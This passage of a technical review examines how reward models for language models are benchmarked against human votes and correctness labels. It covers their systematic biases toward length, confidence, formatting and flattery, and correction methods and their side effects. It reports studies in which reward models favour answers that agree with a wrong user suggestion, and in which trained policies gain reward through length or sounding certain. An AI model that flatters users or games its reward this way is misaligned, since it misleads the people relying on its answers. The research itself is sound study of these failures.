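| Factuality | 475 | GPT-4o judged it accurate, and Claude picked it as the most accurate of the four |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program confirmed that it met a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Mathematics | 183 | It matched the answer that models gave most often, and a person checked it |
| Safety | 450 | It followed a written policy on what to refuse, according to GPT-4o and a person |
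| Focus | 495 | It answered the actual prompt, while the others answered altered versions |
| Ties | 102 | It was one of several correct answers |

The overall score is the unweighted average of the six subset scores, so the 160 prompts on precise instructions count as much as the 495 on focus. Scores look lower than on a test with two responses because the right response must score higher than three others. If a reward model ranked the right response above each wrong one 90 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would score 73 per cent.

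Frick and colleagues criticise benchmarks that create wrong responses artificially, because the errors may look different from the ones models normally make. Malik and colleagues' experiments support this concern. Reward models were better at spotting factual errors that a language model had inserted on request than errors it had made by itself. The factuality subset still includes both kinds, because using only natural errors would have made it smaller. Malik and colleagues collected responses from 20 models because they also found that reward models slightly favour responses from the language model they were built on.

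A reward model can score high on RewardBench 2 without agreeing with people's choices. In one safety prompt, a user asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The benchmark counts a refusal as correct, but the user might well have voted for one of the responses that gave a guide. In another, a user asks about the origin of the word "politics" and requests an emoji at the end of every sentence. The four responses give almost the same explanation, and a program picks the correct one by checking for emojis, while an Arena visitor might care more about the explanation.

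The benchmark also leaves out many cases on which people would disagree. Malik and colleagues discarded about 30 per cent of the factuality prompts because GPT-4o and Claude disagreed, and removed areas of the safety policy that are still under debate. They wanted to test skills without choosing between subjective preferences. A perfect model could score close to 100 per cent on such a test, but not when scored against single human votes.

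### The same models on both kinds of test

Liu and colleagues at Skywork tested many reward models on both kinds of benchmark. Each figure is the percentage of labels matched:

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE, correct answers | PPE, human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.0 | 64.8 | 64.1 | 59.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1 | 71.8 | 62.5 | 62.2 |
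| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 64.4 | 64.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 68.3 | 65.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 75.1 | 70.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 83.4 | 77.3 |

INF-ORM beat the smallest Skywork-V2 model by 10 points on RewardBench and 15 on RewardBench 2, but correctly predicted human votes slightly less often. A developer choosing between the two by either benchmark would have picked the worse predictor of votes, which is also more than 100 times as large. Within the Skywork-V2 series, whose models share training data, both benchmark scores rise along with accuracy at predicting votes.

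RewardBench has also become less informative as developers have aimed for high scores on it. Liu and colleagues found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, results on other benchmarks could rise, fall or stay the same. Of the 20 highest-scoring models on RewardBench, 16 used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data.

Malik and colleagues report a closer relationship. Across 17 reward models they trained, scores on RewardBench 2 and on PPE's human votes correlated at 0.89. But three of these models were trained on reversed labels, and two of those did very badly on both tests. Without those three, the correlation falls to 0.46. The remaining 14 models' scores range from 49.8 to 72.6 per cent on RewardBench 2, but only from 59.5 to 63.5 per cent on human votes.

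The best of the three models with reversed labels scored 41.4 per cent on RewardBench 2 but predicted 62.2 per cent of human votes, one percentage point less than the model with the top RewardBench 2 score. A model can therefore score poorly on a correctness test and still agree with voters about as often as a typical model, and a large improvement on such a test may hardly change that agreement.

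### A public and a private model on Arena votes

The Skywork-V2 models' results on human votes come from a public dataset, and the models' training data may have included other votes from Arena. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides a separate test, comparing Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B with a private reward model that Arena built for its own use. Arena's model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on more than five million human preferences with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Both the test votes and the table below exclude ties.

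| Type of question | Pairs | Arena's model | Skywork's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other expert knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday questions | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

Across all 891 pairs, Arena's model matched about 75 per cent of the votes and Skywork's about 62 per cent. The samples are small, and on coding, sampling error alone could put the true accuracy of Skywork's model between 50 and 64 per cent, so it may have done little better than guessing.

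The same Skywork model had matched 70.6 per cent of the votes in PPE. The newer pairs may be harder because recent chatbots are closer in quality, or the model's training data may have resembled the PPE votes more closely. Arena's model is four times as large and was trained on data from the same site's visitors, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of size and data. Several of the paper's authors also work at Arena.

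No model can do better than the ceiling except by luck, so given the result for Arena's model, the ceiling on these votes must be about 75 per cent or higher. By the formulas above, two visitors judging the same pair would then agree at least about 63 per cent of the time.

Li and colleagues also ranked 18 chatbots by the scores that each reward model gave their responses, and compared the rankings with Arena's public leaderboards, which come from human votes. These are the rank correlations:

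| Type of question | Arena's model | Skywork's model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Other expert knowledge | 0.87 | 0.25 |

On other expert knowledge, the two reward models were only six points apart in pairwise accuracy, but one reproduced the leaderboard fairly well and the other hardly at all. Scattered errors would mostly cancel out over 300 questions, so Skywork's errors seem to have consistently favoured some chatbots over others, as reward model 2's single mistake did in the invented example.

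### Single scores against written judgements

A generative judge's written reasoning should help it catch mistakes that a single pass through a network would miss. Liu and colleagues' results on PPE show how much this helps with each kind of label:

| Scorer | Type | Correct answers | Human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Single score | 64.4% | 64.2% |
| J1-Llama-70B | Judge | 72.9% | 66.3% |
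| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | Judge | 60.4% | 65.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Judge | 69.2% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 67.1% | 67.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Single score | 75.1% | 70.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Single score | 83.4% | 77.3% |

INF-ORM and J1 are both built on Llama models with 70 billion parameters. J1, the reasoning judge, was 8.5 points better than INF-ORM at finding correct answers but only 2.1 points better at predicting votes. Their training also differed, so reasoning may not explain all of either gap. The pattern would still make sense if voters often don't check the facts, because finding an error that the voter missed doesn't help a judge predict the vote. Running J1 32 times on each pair and taking the majority verdict raised its agreement with voters by only 0.7 points.

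The older single-score models agreed with human votes less often than the best judges did, while the two Skywork-V2 models with eight billion parameters agreed more often. This suggests that training data matters more than whether the scorer writes out its reasoning. But the judges in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and current language models might do considerably better.

On RewardBench 2, reward models and judges have different strengths. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads Malik and colleagues' published ranking with 84.1 per cent, ahead of the judge LMUnit at 82.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5. Gemini scored 12 points higher than Skywork's model on mathematics but 18 points lower on focus. The comparison favours general-purpose judges like Gemini, because Malik and colleagues prompted them in two ways, either to pick the best of four responses or to rate each from 1 to 10, and reported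 whichever worked better. When rating, the judges often gave several responses the same number.

On images labelled by Zhu and colleagues' designers, models matched the designers' majority choice at rates close to guessing. Six judges that can read images matched it 50.9 to 53.9 per cent of the time, and HPSv2.1, a single-score model trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons of AI-generated images, matched it 54.3 per cent of the time.

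When Zhu and colleagues swapped the order of the two images, the judges chose the same position again, and so the other design, in 44 to 87 per cent of pairs. Models that score each image separately don't have this weakness, because the order doesn't affect their scores. When the judges chose the same design in both orders, they agreed with the designers 55 to 66 per cent of the time.

Judges are also slow, because they may write hundreds of tokens for each comparison. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* combines the two approaches in one language model. The model reads both responses and first answers with a single token, A or B. The probabilities of the possible first tokens show how confident it is. It writes out its reasoning only if A and B have similar probabilities and other tokens also have a noticeable probability.

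At eight billion parameters, quick answers averaged 77.6 per cent on three benchmarks, and full reasoning on every pair averaged 84.2 per cent. The hybrid averaged 84.3 per cent with 22.5 per cent fewer tokens than full reasoning. It saved 39.1 per cent of tokens on RewardBench but only 6.2 per cent on JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions with objective answers, because its confidence there was rarely high enough to skip the reasoning.

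Skywork's single-score model, built on the same base model, averaged 83.2 per cent on these benchmarks, about one point below the hybrid. But the hybrid was trained on 20,000 examples and Skywork's model on 26 million, so written reasoning may partly make up for having fewer labels. None of the three benchmarks consists of Arena votes, and their labels mostly reflect correctness. J1's large advantage on correct answers mostly disappeared on human votes, so the hybrid's gains may not carry over to them either.

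### Whether the probabilities are right

Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the score margin. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested whether larger margins really do mean more reliable choices. They took the Bradley–Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard and turned the scores of the four responses to each prompt into probabilities, using an extension of the Bradley–Terry model to more than two items:

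P(response i is best) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3) + e^(r_4)).

In the bread example, answers A, B and C scored 2.1, 0.4 and −1.7. If a fourth answer scored −0.5, A would have a 78 per cent chance of being best, B 14 per cent, the fourth answer 6 per cent and C 2 per cent. The paper's appendix prints the formula with the scores themselves instead of their exponentials. This is probably a mistake, because many reward models give negative scores, and the results would then not be valid probabilities.

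The researchers sorted the predictions into ten bins, from 0–10 per cent up to 90–100 per cent. In each bin they compared the average prediction with how often the response was the right one. The expected calibration error is the average gap, with each bin weighted by the number of predictions in it. In the invented example at the start of this section, this error would be 0 for reward model 1 and 0.18 for reward model 2.

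Models with a smaller calibration error tended to have higher scores on RewardBench 2, though some were more accurate than their calibration would suggest. The link was strongest for focus and safety and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest this is because a response can be partly on topic or partly safe, so confidence can rise gradually with quality, whereas one small slip makes a mathematical answer wrong.

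A reward model can be well calibrated on RewardBench 2 without its probabilities matching people's preferences. If 60 per cent of raters would choose A over B, a model calibrated to raters should give A a probability of 60 per cent. RewardBench 2 has no cases with split preferences like this, because one response always counts as correct. Arena votes would allow a better test, even with one vote per pair. Researchers could take all pairs where the model gives one response a probability near 60 per cent and check whether voters chose that response about 60 per cent of the time.

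Dividing every score by the same number can sometimes repair poor calibration, because it changes the predicted probabilities but not the order of the responses. Reward model 2 in the example was right 80 per cent of the time but predicted 98 per cent. Dividing its scores by 2.9 would reduce its margins from 4 to about 1.4 and its predictions to 80 per cent. If a model is overconfident about poetry and underconfident about tax, a single number cannot correct both errors.

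Thies and colleagues left out the Ties subset, which tests the margins in another way. Its questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow," have several equally good answers. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the differences among the right ones.

Suppose "red" scores 3.0, "green" 2.4, "blue" 1.9 and "brown" 1.0. The model passes the first part because all the right answers score higher than the wrong one, "brown". It fails the second because the gap between the highest and lowest right answers, "red" and "blue", is 1.1, while the gap between "blue" and "brown" is only 0.9. A margin of 1.1 also implies that 75 per cent of people would prefer "red" to "blue" as an answer, which is hard to believe.

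Models that do well elsewhere on RewardBench 2 can be weak on its Ties subset. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B has a higher average than INF-ORM on the benchmark, but scores 72.9 on Ties against INF-ORM's 86.2. The smallest Skywork-V2 model scores 34.0. Training data can also make a large difference. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 62.4 after Malik and colleagues trained it on the Tulu preference data, 56.0 after training on Skywork's older data, and 87.6 after training on both.

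Arbitrary score differences between good answers matter most in reinforcement learning. A policy trained with the scores above would gain more reward by switching from one right answer, "blue", to another, "red", than by correcting the wrong answer "brown" to "blue", so it would have more incentive to always answer "red" than to fix mistakes.

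## Systematic errors: length, style, confidence and flattery

If a reward model matches human preferences on 80 per cent of pairs, its mistakes on the other 20 per cent may be scattered, or they may all go the same way, for instance by scoring the longer response too high. The fifth step in the inference from "this response scores higher" to "people would judge it better" depends on the mistakes being scattered. Tests of length, formatting, confidence and flattery show that many are systematic.

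### How a feature earns a reward of its own

Suppose raters don't care about length, but longer answers tend to contain more useful information, so the longer response wins in 80 per cent of the training pairs. The best prediction from length alone is then that the longer response has an 80 per cent chance of winning, which in the Bradley–Terry model is a score margin of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Length is much easier for a network to detect than usefulness. When the network can't reliably detect which response is more useful, it lowers its training loss by scoring the longer response about 1.39 higher.

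Suppose the content of a new pair of responses favours the shorter one by a margin of 1.0, which means a 73 per cent chance that it is preferred. If the evidence from length is independent of the evidence from content, the length bonus of 1.39 gives the longer response a margin of 0.39, or a 60 per cent chance. This is a reasonable prediction for pairs like those in the training data. It fails when somebody pads an answer, because the padding receives the bonus without adding the information that came with length in the training data.

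Average accuracy can hide a reward model's preference for longer responses. Suppose the better response is longer in 800 of 1,000 test pairs. One model judges content and gets 85 per cent right, both on those pairs and on the other 200. Another favours longer responses and gets 95 per cent of the 800 right but only half of the 200. The second model's average is 86 per cent, so it looks better than the first.

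Real reward models show the same pattern. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports that INF-ORM, the 70-billion-parameter scorer, got 96.6 per cent on the paper's subset of RewardBench. On RM-Bench, which varies the style of the better and worse responses, INF-ORM was right on 92.8 per cent of pairs when the better response had the more elaborate style, but on only 52.4 per cent when the better response was plainer.

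### Tastes that people share and tastes that they don't

A reward model that scores bulleted lists highly may simply have learned that people like lists. To find out, researchers need human votes on responses that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers that differed in one of five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewritten versions so that side effects of rewriting would affect both. For each feature, they collected three votes on each of 100 pairs. Online workers judged four of the features, and three of the researchers judged vagueness because those questions were about language research.

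They then scored the pairs with four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork's older preference data:

| Feature added | How often people chose that version | How often the reward models did |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | About as often as the models | 89.5% |
| Flattery | About 50% | Somewhat less than people |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | Much less often than the models | About 61% |

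People and the models both preferred structured responses. People rejected the longer, padded version two times in three, whereas the models chose it three times in five. The models were close to neutral on jargon, so they failed to reflect people's strong dislike of it.

Averaged over the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs. The paper calls this rate "miscalibration", though it doesn't measure whether predicted probabilities match actual choices. The rate was 12.6 per cent for structure, 40.6 per cent for flattery and over 50 per cent for both jargon and vagueness.

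Some of this disagreement comes from noise in the votes. On average, 71.9 per cent of the votes on the length pairs and 74.1 per cent on the flattery pairs went with the majority. Three people choosing at random between two responses would average about 75 per cent. The majority on a single pair is therefore an unreliable standard for these features, even though people clearly lean against padding overall. Noise alone doesn't explain the models' disagreement with people on jargon, however. A rule that always picked the version with less jargon would have disagreed with the majority on 21 per cent of pairs, less than half as often as the models did.

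Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured the correlation between the amount of a feature and preference, which averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model. Adding these features made people slightly less likely to prefer a response and made the reward model considerably more likely to score it higher.

The training data explain part of this. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs where only one response was structured, the label favoured that response 65.5 per cent of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4 per cent, although people in the controlled test mostly rejected jargon. In ordinary answers, technical terms often come with expertise, and the labels a model is trained on don't show which of the two earned the preference. The labels showed no comparable preference for length or vagueness. Simple counts can't show where those biases came from, because long and short answers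 in ordinary data differ in many other ways.

Generative judges also favour flattery. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people split about evenly.

### Length bias in both directions

Developers have known about length bias for years and have tried to train it out. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports that some have overcorrected. The paper tests five reward models: three from the Skywork-V2 series, one from Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 project, and an older one built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

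A Llama model wrote three solutions to each problem in a set of school mathematics problems. One was wrong and about 184 words long, one was correct and about 171 words long, and one was a padded version of the correct solution, averaging 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one. The last column gives the result after a correction described below.

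| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Long, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| RewardBench 2, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones when they were equally long, and looked accurate only when the correct one was longer. The four newer models did worse when the correct solution was long. Preferring a wrong solution because the correct one is wordy is an error, though preferring the shorter of two correct solutions is reasonable. Part of the drop may instead be due to mistakes that the Llama model introduced while padding the solutions.

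The reversal is not general either. On the varied responses in RewardBench 2, all four newer models still tended to score longer responses higher, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. A single "length bias" figure for a reward model can mislead because the direction of the bias depends on the task.

### Confidence

Fein and colleagues next put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers to questions from four tests of knowledge and reasoning. When only the correct answer had this hedge, the share of pairs in which it scored higher fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On multiple-choice mathematics, the Llama-based Skywork model gave the hedged correct answer the higher score only 26.5 per cent of the time.

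Hedging a wrong answer should raise its score, or at least not lower it. When both answers were the same wrong one, this Skywork model scored the hedged version higher in at most 10 per cent of cases on any of the four tests. Training a policy on such scores rewards it for sounding certain, whether or not it is right.

The models probably learned some of this preference from raters, since people also give assertive answers higher marks and overlook more of the errors in them. Fein and colleagues collected no human votes on their pairs, so their experiment can't show whether the models have copied people's preference or exaggerated it. Either way, it is a flaw for users who want correct answers.

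### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023), the best-known early evidence on flattery, found that preference models often scored responses that agreed with the user higher than correct ones. One objection to such tests is that the scorer may not know the answer, in which case deferring to the user is defensible.

Fein and colleagues removed that excuse. They kept only questions on which the reward model gave its highest score to the correct answer when the user offered no opinion. Then they added a line to the prompt in which the user suggested an answer, and counted how often the suggested answer got the highest score:

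| Reward model | Wrong suggestion | Correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| RewardBench 2, Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |

A model without this bias would score 0 per cent in the middle column and 100 per cent in the right column. The Skywork models are much better than the DeBERTa model, which favoured the user's view about equally often whether the user was right or wrong. But even the best model dropped its first-ranked answer in nearly a quarter of cases.

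This result does not necessarily conflict with the votes that Bharadwaj and colleagues collected, in which reward models chose flattering responses no more often than people did, because the two tests measure different things. The prompts in the voting study expressed opinions, such as the view that modern art is lazy, and the added flattery mostly affected tone. A reward model can favor a friendly tone as moderately as people do and still too readily favor responses that give up a fact. Small tendencies of either kind can grow once a policy trains against the scores, as in the GPT-4o episode described in the section on selection.

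### Familiar writing styles

A reward model may also favour text that reads like the output of a particular language model. To test this, Fein and colleagues took 4,800 responses to real users' prompts and measured how predictable each one was to ten language models. For each model, they subtracted the response's typical predictability across the other nine, which left a measure of how much the response resembled that model's writing in particular. They then correlated this measure with the reward.

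The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but some were larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The highest corresponds to about 14 per cent of the variation in how the responses ranked. Because these correlations come from ordinary responses rather than controlled pairs, text typical of that model may simply have been better. Similarly, the three Skywork scorers showed negative correlations with text typical of the older Llama 2 models, but that text may simply have been worse.

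### Training pairs that break the link

One remedy is to add training pairs in which the feature goes along with the worse response. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. Label the chosen and rejected responses in the existing data for the feature, such as jargon.
2. Keep the pairs in which neither response has it.
3. Have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add the feature.
4. Continue training the reward model on pairs of the original chosen response and the rewritten rejected one.

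The loss function makes these pairs most effective where the bias is strongest. Suppose the model scores the chosen response 1.0 above the rejected one, and adding jargon to the rejected response raises its score by 1.5. The margin falls to −0.5, and the size of the loss gradient with respect to each score rises from 0.27 to 0.62. If the jargon had not raised the score, the model would learn little from the new pair.

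Between 500 and 1,000 new pairs per feature were enough to change the scores noticeably. Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and RewardBench results hardly changed. The benefit was uneven:

| Feature | Change in disagreement (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
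| Flattery | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements on vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from chance. The small increases for flattery and structure are not, but they are to be expected. The reward models already favored structure about as much as people did and flattery somewhat less, so training against either feature would move them away from human preferences. The method assumes that the feature is always undesirable, and developers need to check this against human votes before using it.

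### Removing a direction from the activations

Retraining is unnecessary if the bias occupies a simple place inside the network. A reward model's score is w · h, where h is the hidden state at the last token and w the weights of the final layer. Fein and colleagues estimate the direction in which h moves when a feature is present:

p = average h with the feature − average h without it,

scaled to length 1. They then subtract the part of each hidden state that lies along p:

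h′ = h − (p · h)p.

The correction changes the score by −(w · p)(p · h). If w · p is 0.5, and p · h is 4 for a long answer and 1 for a short one, the long answer loses 2.0 points and the short one loses 0.5. This removes the long answer's 1.5-point length bonus without changing how the score depends on directions orthogonal to p.

Correcting for length narrowed the gap between short and long correct solutions in all five reward models, as the table above shows. In the DeBERTa model, it removed the advantage of long solutions, but the model was no better than guessing before or after the correction. Correcting for hedging cut the average penalty from 22.6 points to roughly zero. On RewardBench 2, the length correction lowered accuracy by less than a point on average, and the hedging correction did not lower it.

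The correction for hedging weakens a sound preference along with the bias. When a reward model can identify the right answer, it should score the direct version above the hedged one. The Llama-based Skywork model did so on practically every mathematics question before the correction, but on only 59.9 per cent afterwards.

In a more practical test, Fein and colleagues checked whether the corrected models picked better responses. Each reward model chose among 64 solutions to mathematics problems it had not seen. The length correction raised average accuracy from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent, but the DeBERTa model accounted for all of the gain, and none of the other four changed by more than 0.2 points. On open-ended prompts, a judge that adjusts for length preferred the corrected model's choices for four of the five reward models and the original choices for the RewardBench 2 model.

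The method works less well for flattery. Removing the direction for agreement cut the rate at which the Qwen-based 8B Skywork model followed wrong suggestions from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent on one collection of reasoning tasks. But on questions the model would have got wrong by itself, it also cut the rate at which a correct suggestion led the model to the right answer, from 57.0 to 16.8 per cent. Agreement with a user produces similar activations whether the user is right or wrong, so the correction suppresses both kinds.

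Fein and colleagues put model-specific style in the same category and argue that no single direction could remove it, because style is closely tied to content. Their evidence for this is weaker, because after they removed one direction, a simple classifier could hardly detect the style any more in four of the five models, as also happened with length.

### Subtracting a penalty for length

The simplest remedy leaves the network alone and subtracts points for every character:

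corrected score = score − 0.001 × number of characters.

A more flexible version estimates the typical score at each length from many responses and subtracts that. Shinoda and colleagues compared both with a method of their own. They look for individual neurons whose activity rises or falls with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or words repeated from the question. They then fix these neurons, less than 2 per cent of the total, at their median values. The results on RM-Bench for FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3, show the choices a developer faces:

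| Correction | Better response more elaborate | Better response plainer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Penalty per character | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Typical score at each length | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Fixed neurons | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Subtracting the typical score gained 30 points on one kind of pair and lost 29 on the other, so it mostly reversed the bias. Fixing neurons neither helped nor hurt this reward model. The plain penalty did best overall, but its size of 0.001 suits the scale of this model's scores and might be far too large or too small for another model.

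The differences carried over to training. Shinoda and colleagues used each version of FsfairX to label responses and trained a Llama policy on the labels. Adding the penalty raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 37.8 to 44.0 per cent, but lowered its unadjusted win rate from 49.7 to 46.9 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge, so part of the drop in the unadjusted rate may reflect its bias toward long answers.

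### When one bias replaces another

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, May 2026), which shares several authors with *One Bias After Another*, points out that length, confidence, flattery and formatting are correlated with one another and with quality. If a correction of any kind stops a policy from gaining reward through one of them, the policy still gains reward through the others, and training may push it further toward those.

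Their main experiment trained a three-billion-parameter Llama policy by reinforcement learning against the Llama-based Skywork-V2 model, with length penalties of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They repeated each run four times:

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

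Stated confidence also became a worse guide to correctness. The chance that a correct answer was stated with more confidence than a wrong one fell from 72 to 65 per cent. Multiple-choice accuracy and the tendency to give in to a user's objections did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage.

It is less clear that the policy became more confident because the reward model rewards confidence. A policy that has to be brief may drop caveats just to save words. The rise in confidence is also small compared with the 15-point loss of accuracy, some of which may come from having less room to work towards an answer. A run that penalised length but held the reward for confidence constant would distinguish between these explanations. Whatever the cause, the length correction met its target but made the policy worse.

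Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can rule this out. They construct an example in which four different starting policies share the same reward model, correction and test set. Any score computed on the test set is the same for all four, even if the tester knows the true quality of each response. Yet training against the corrected scores improves one policy cleanly, improves another while strengthening a second bias, and makes the other two worse. The effect of a correction depends on which responses the policy can easily produce, and the test set doesn't include that information.

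One published method for adjusting scores by length reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all responses to a set of open-ended prompts, which is close to ideal. But best-of-N compares responses to the same prompt. In that comparison, the four newer reward models favoured shorter responses after the adjustment, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before.

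To show that a correction has worked, Lamparth and colleagues recommend that developers use the corrected model to train a policy or select its responses, then measure the responses' quality, length, confidence and flattery. They advise testing at least two different policies. None of the 30 published works on remedies that they surveyed reported all the evidence this requires, so developers know little about substitution, including how often it happens.

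### Choosing corrections for each dataset

If correcting one feature shifts the problem to others, correcting several at once might help. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method for correcting seven features together, including length, formatting, confidence, hedging and flattery. The method changes only the final weights that turn the hidden state into a score.

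The method first trains a small network to recognise each feature in the reward model's hidden states, using natural differences between responses and, for most features, deliberate rewrites. For each feature it then finds a direction C in the hidden states that varies with it, and reduces the weights along that direction:

w′ = w − λ(w · C / C · C)C.

With λ = 1 the score no longer depends on that direction, and with λ above 1 the dependence reverses. The method picks the value of λ that changes scores the most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference data by more than two points. Given a new dataset, it ranks the features by how much they affect the scores there and corrects up to four of them, without needing to know which responses people preferred.

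Averaged over five reward models, pairwise accuracy rose on all three benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used:

| Benchmark | Original | Corrected | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, better response plainer | 52.5% | 60.8% | 8.3 |
| Arena votes for the shorter response | 32.8% | 50.8% | 18.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 73.9% | 6.9 |

The two largest gains come from benchmarks where the plainer or shorter response is always better, so any shift towards plainness raises accuracy. Shinoda and colleagues show how much accuracy a correction can lose on the opposite kind of pair. In one case the method corrected length with λ = 1.5, which reverses the original dependence. The two-point limit on ordinary data gives some protection, but Liu and colleagues do not report results for pairs in which the longer or more elaborate response was better. The corrected average on the Arena votes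 was also barely above guessing. Individual models ranged from about 40 to 70 per cent, and three of the five stayed below 50.

The training results bear more directly on substitution. Liu and colleagues trained two policies by reinforcement learning, once against an original seven-billion-parameter reward model and once against the corrected version. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the responses to 100 new prompts:

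| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Too wordy | Flattering | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| | Corrected | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| | Corrected | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

Responses became shorter, and flattery fell rather than rising to replace length. Quality held steady or improved. This is evidence against the idea that optimisation must move to another bias, though Lamparth and colleagues claim only that it can. The numbers are small, since a fall from 8 to 4 per cent is four responses out of 100, and this reward model had gained more than the others from correction on two of the three benchmarks.

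Claude also judged whether each response sounded more certain than its evidence allowed, but Liu and colleagues do not report the results. Without those results, adaptive correction remains untested on the strongest known example of substitution, the rise in stated confidence when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length.

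## Whose judgement the scores represent

OpenAI trained the InstructGPT reward model on the choices of about 40 contractors, and those choices then shaped answers for everyone who used InstructGPT. Treating a higher score as a sign of a better response assumes that the raters represent the people whose judgement is wanted. Even a representative group of raters would disagree with each other, so training has to combine conflicting preferences. Part of a score also comes from the language model the developer started with, rather than from the raters.

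### Votes and strength of preference

Suppose 60 per cent of raters slightly prefer answer A to answer B, by 1 unit, and 40 per cent strongly prefer B, by 10 units. The labels record only which answer won each comparison. A wins 60 per cent of them, so its fitted score is higher than B's by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. But the average strength of preference for A over B is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4 units, which favours B.

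Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give an example with higher stakes. A company trains a chatbot to advise applicants to American colleges. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so most labels favour answers that leave it out. The chatbot learns to omit the grant, which saves the majority a little reading but may deprive poorer students of their chance to afford college.

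The researchers call the missing information "hidden context". It includes anything that affects a rater's choice but is not part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's income or the instructions the rater was following.

### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

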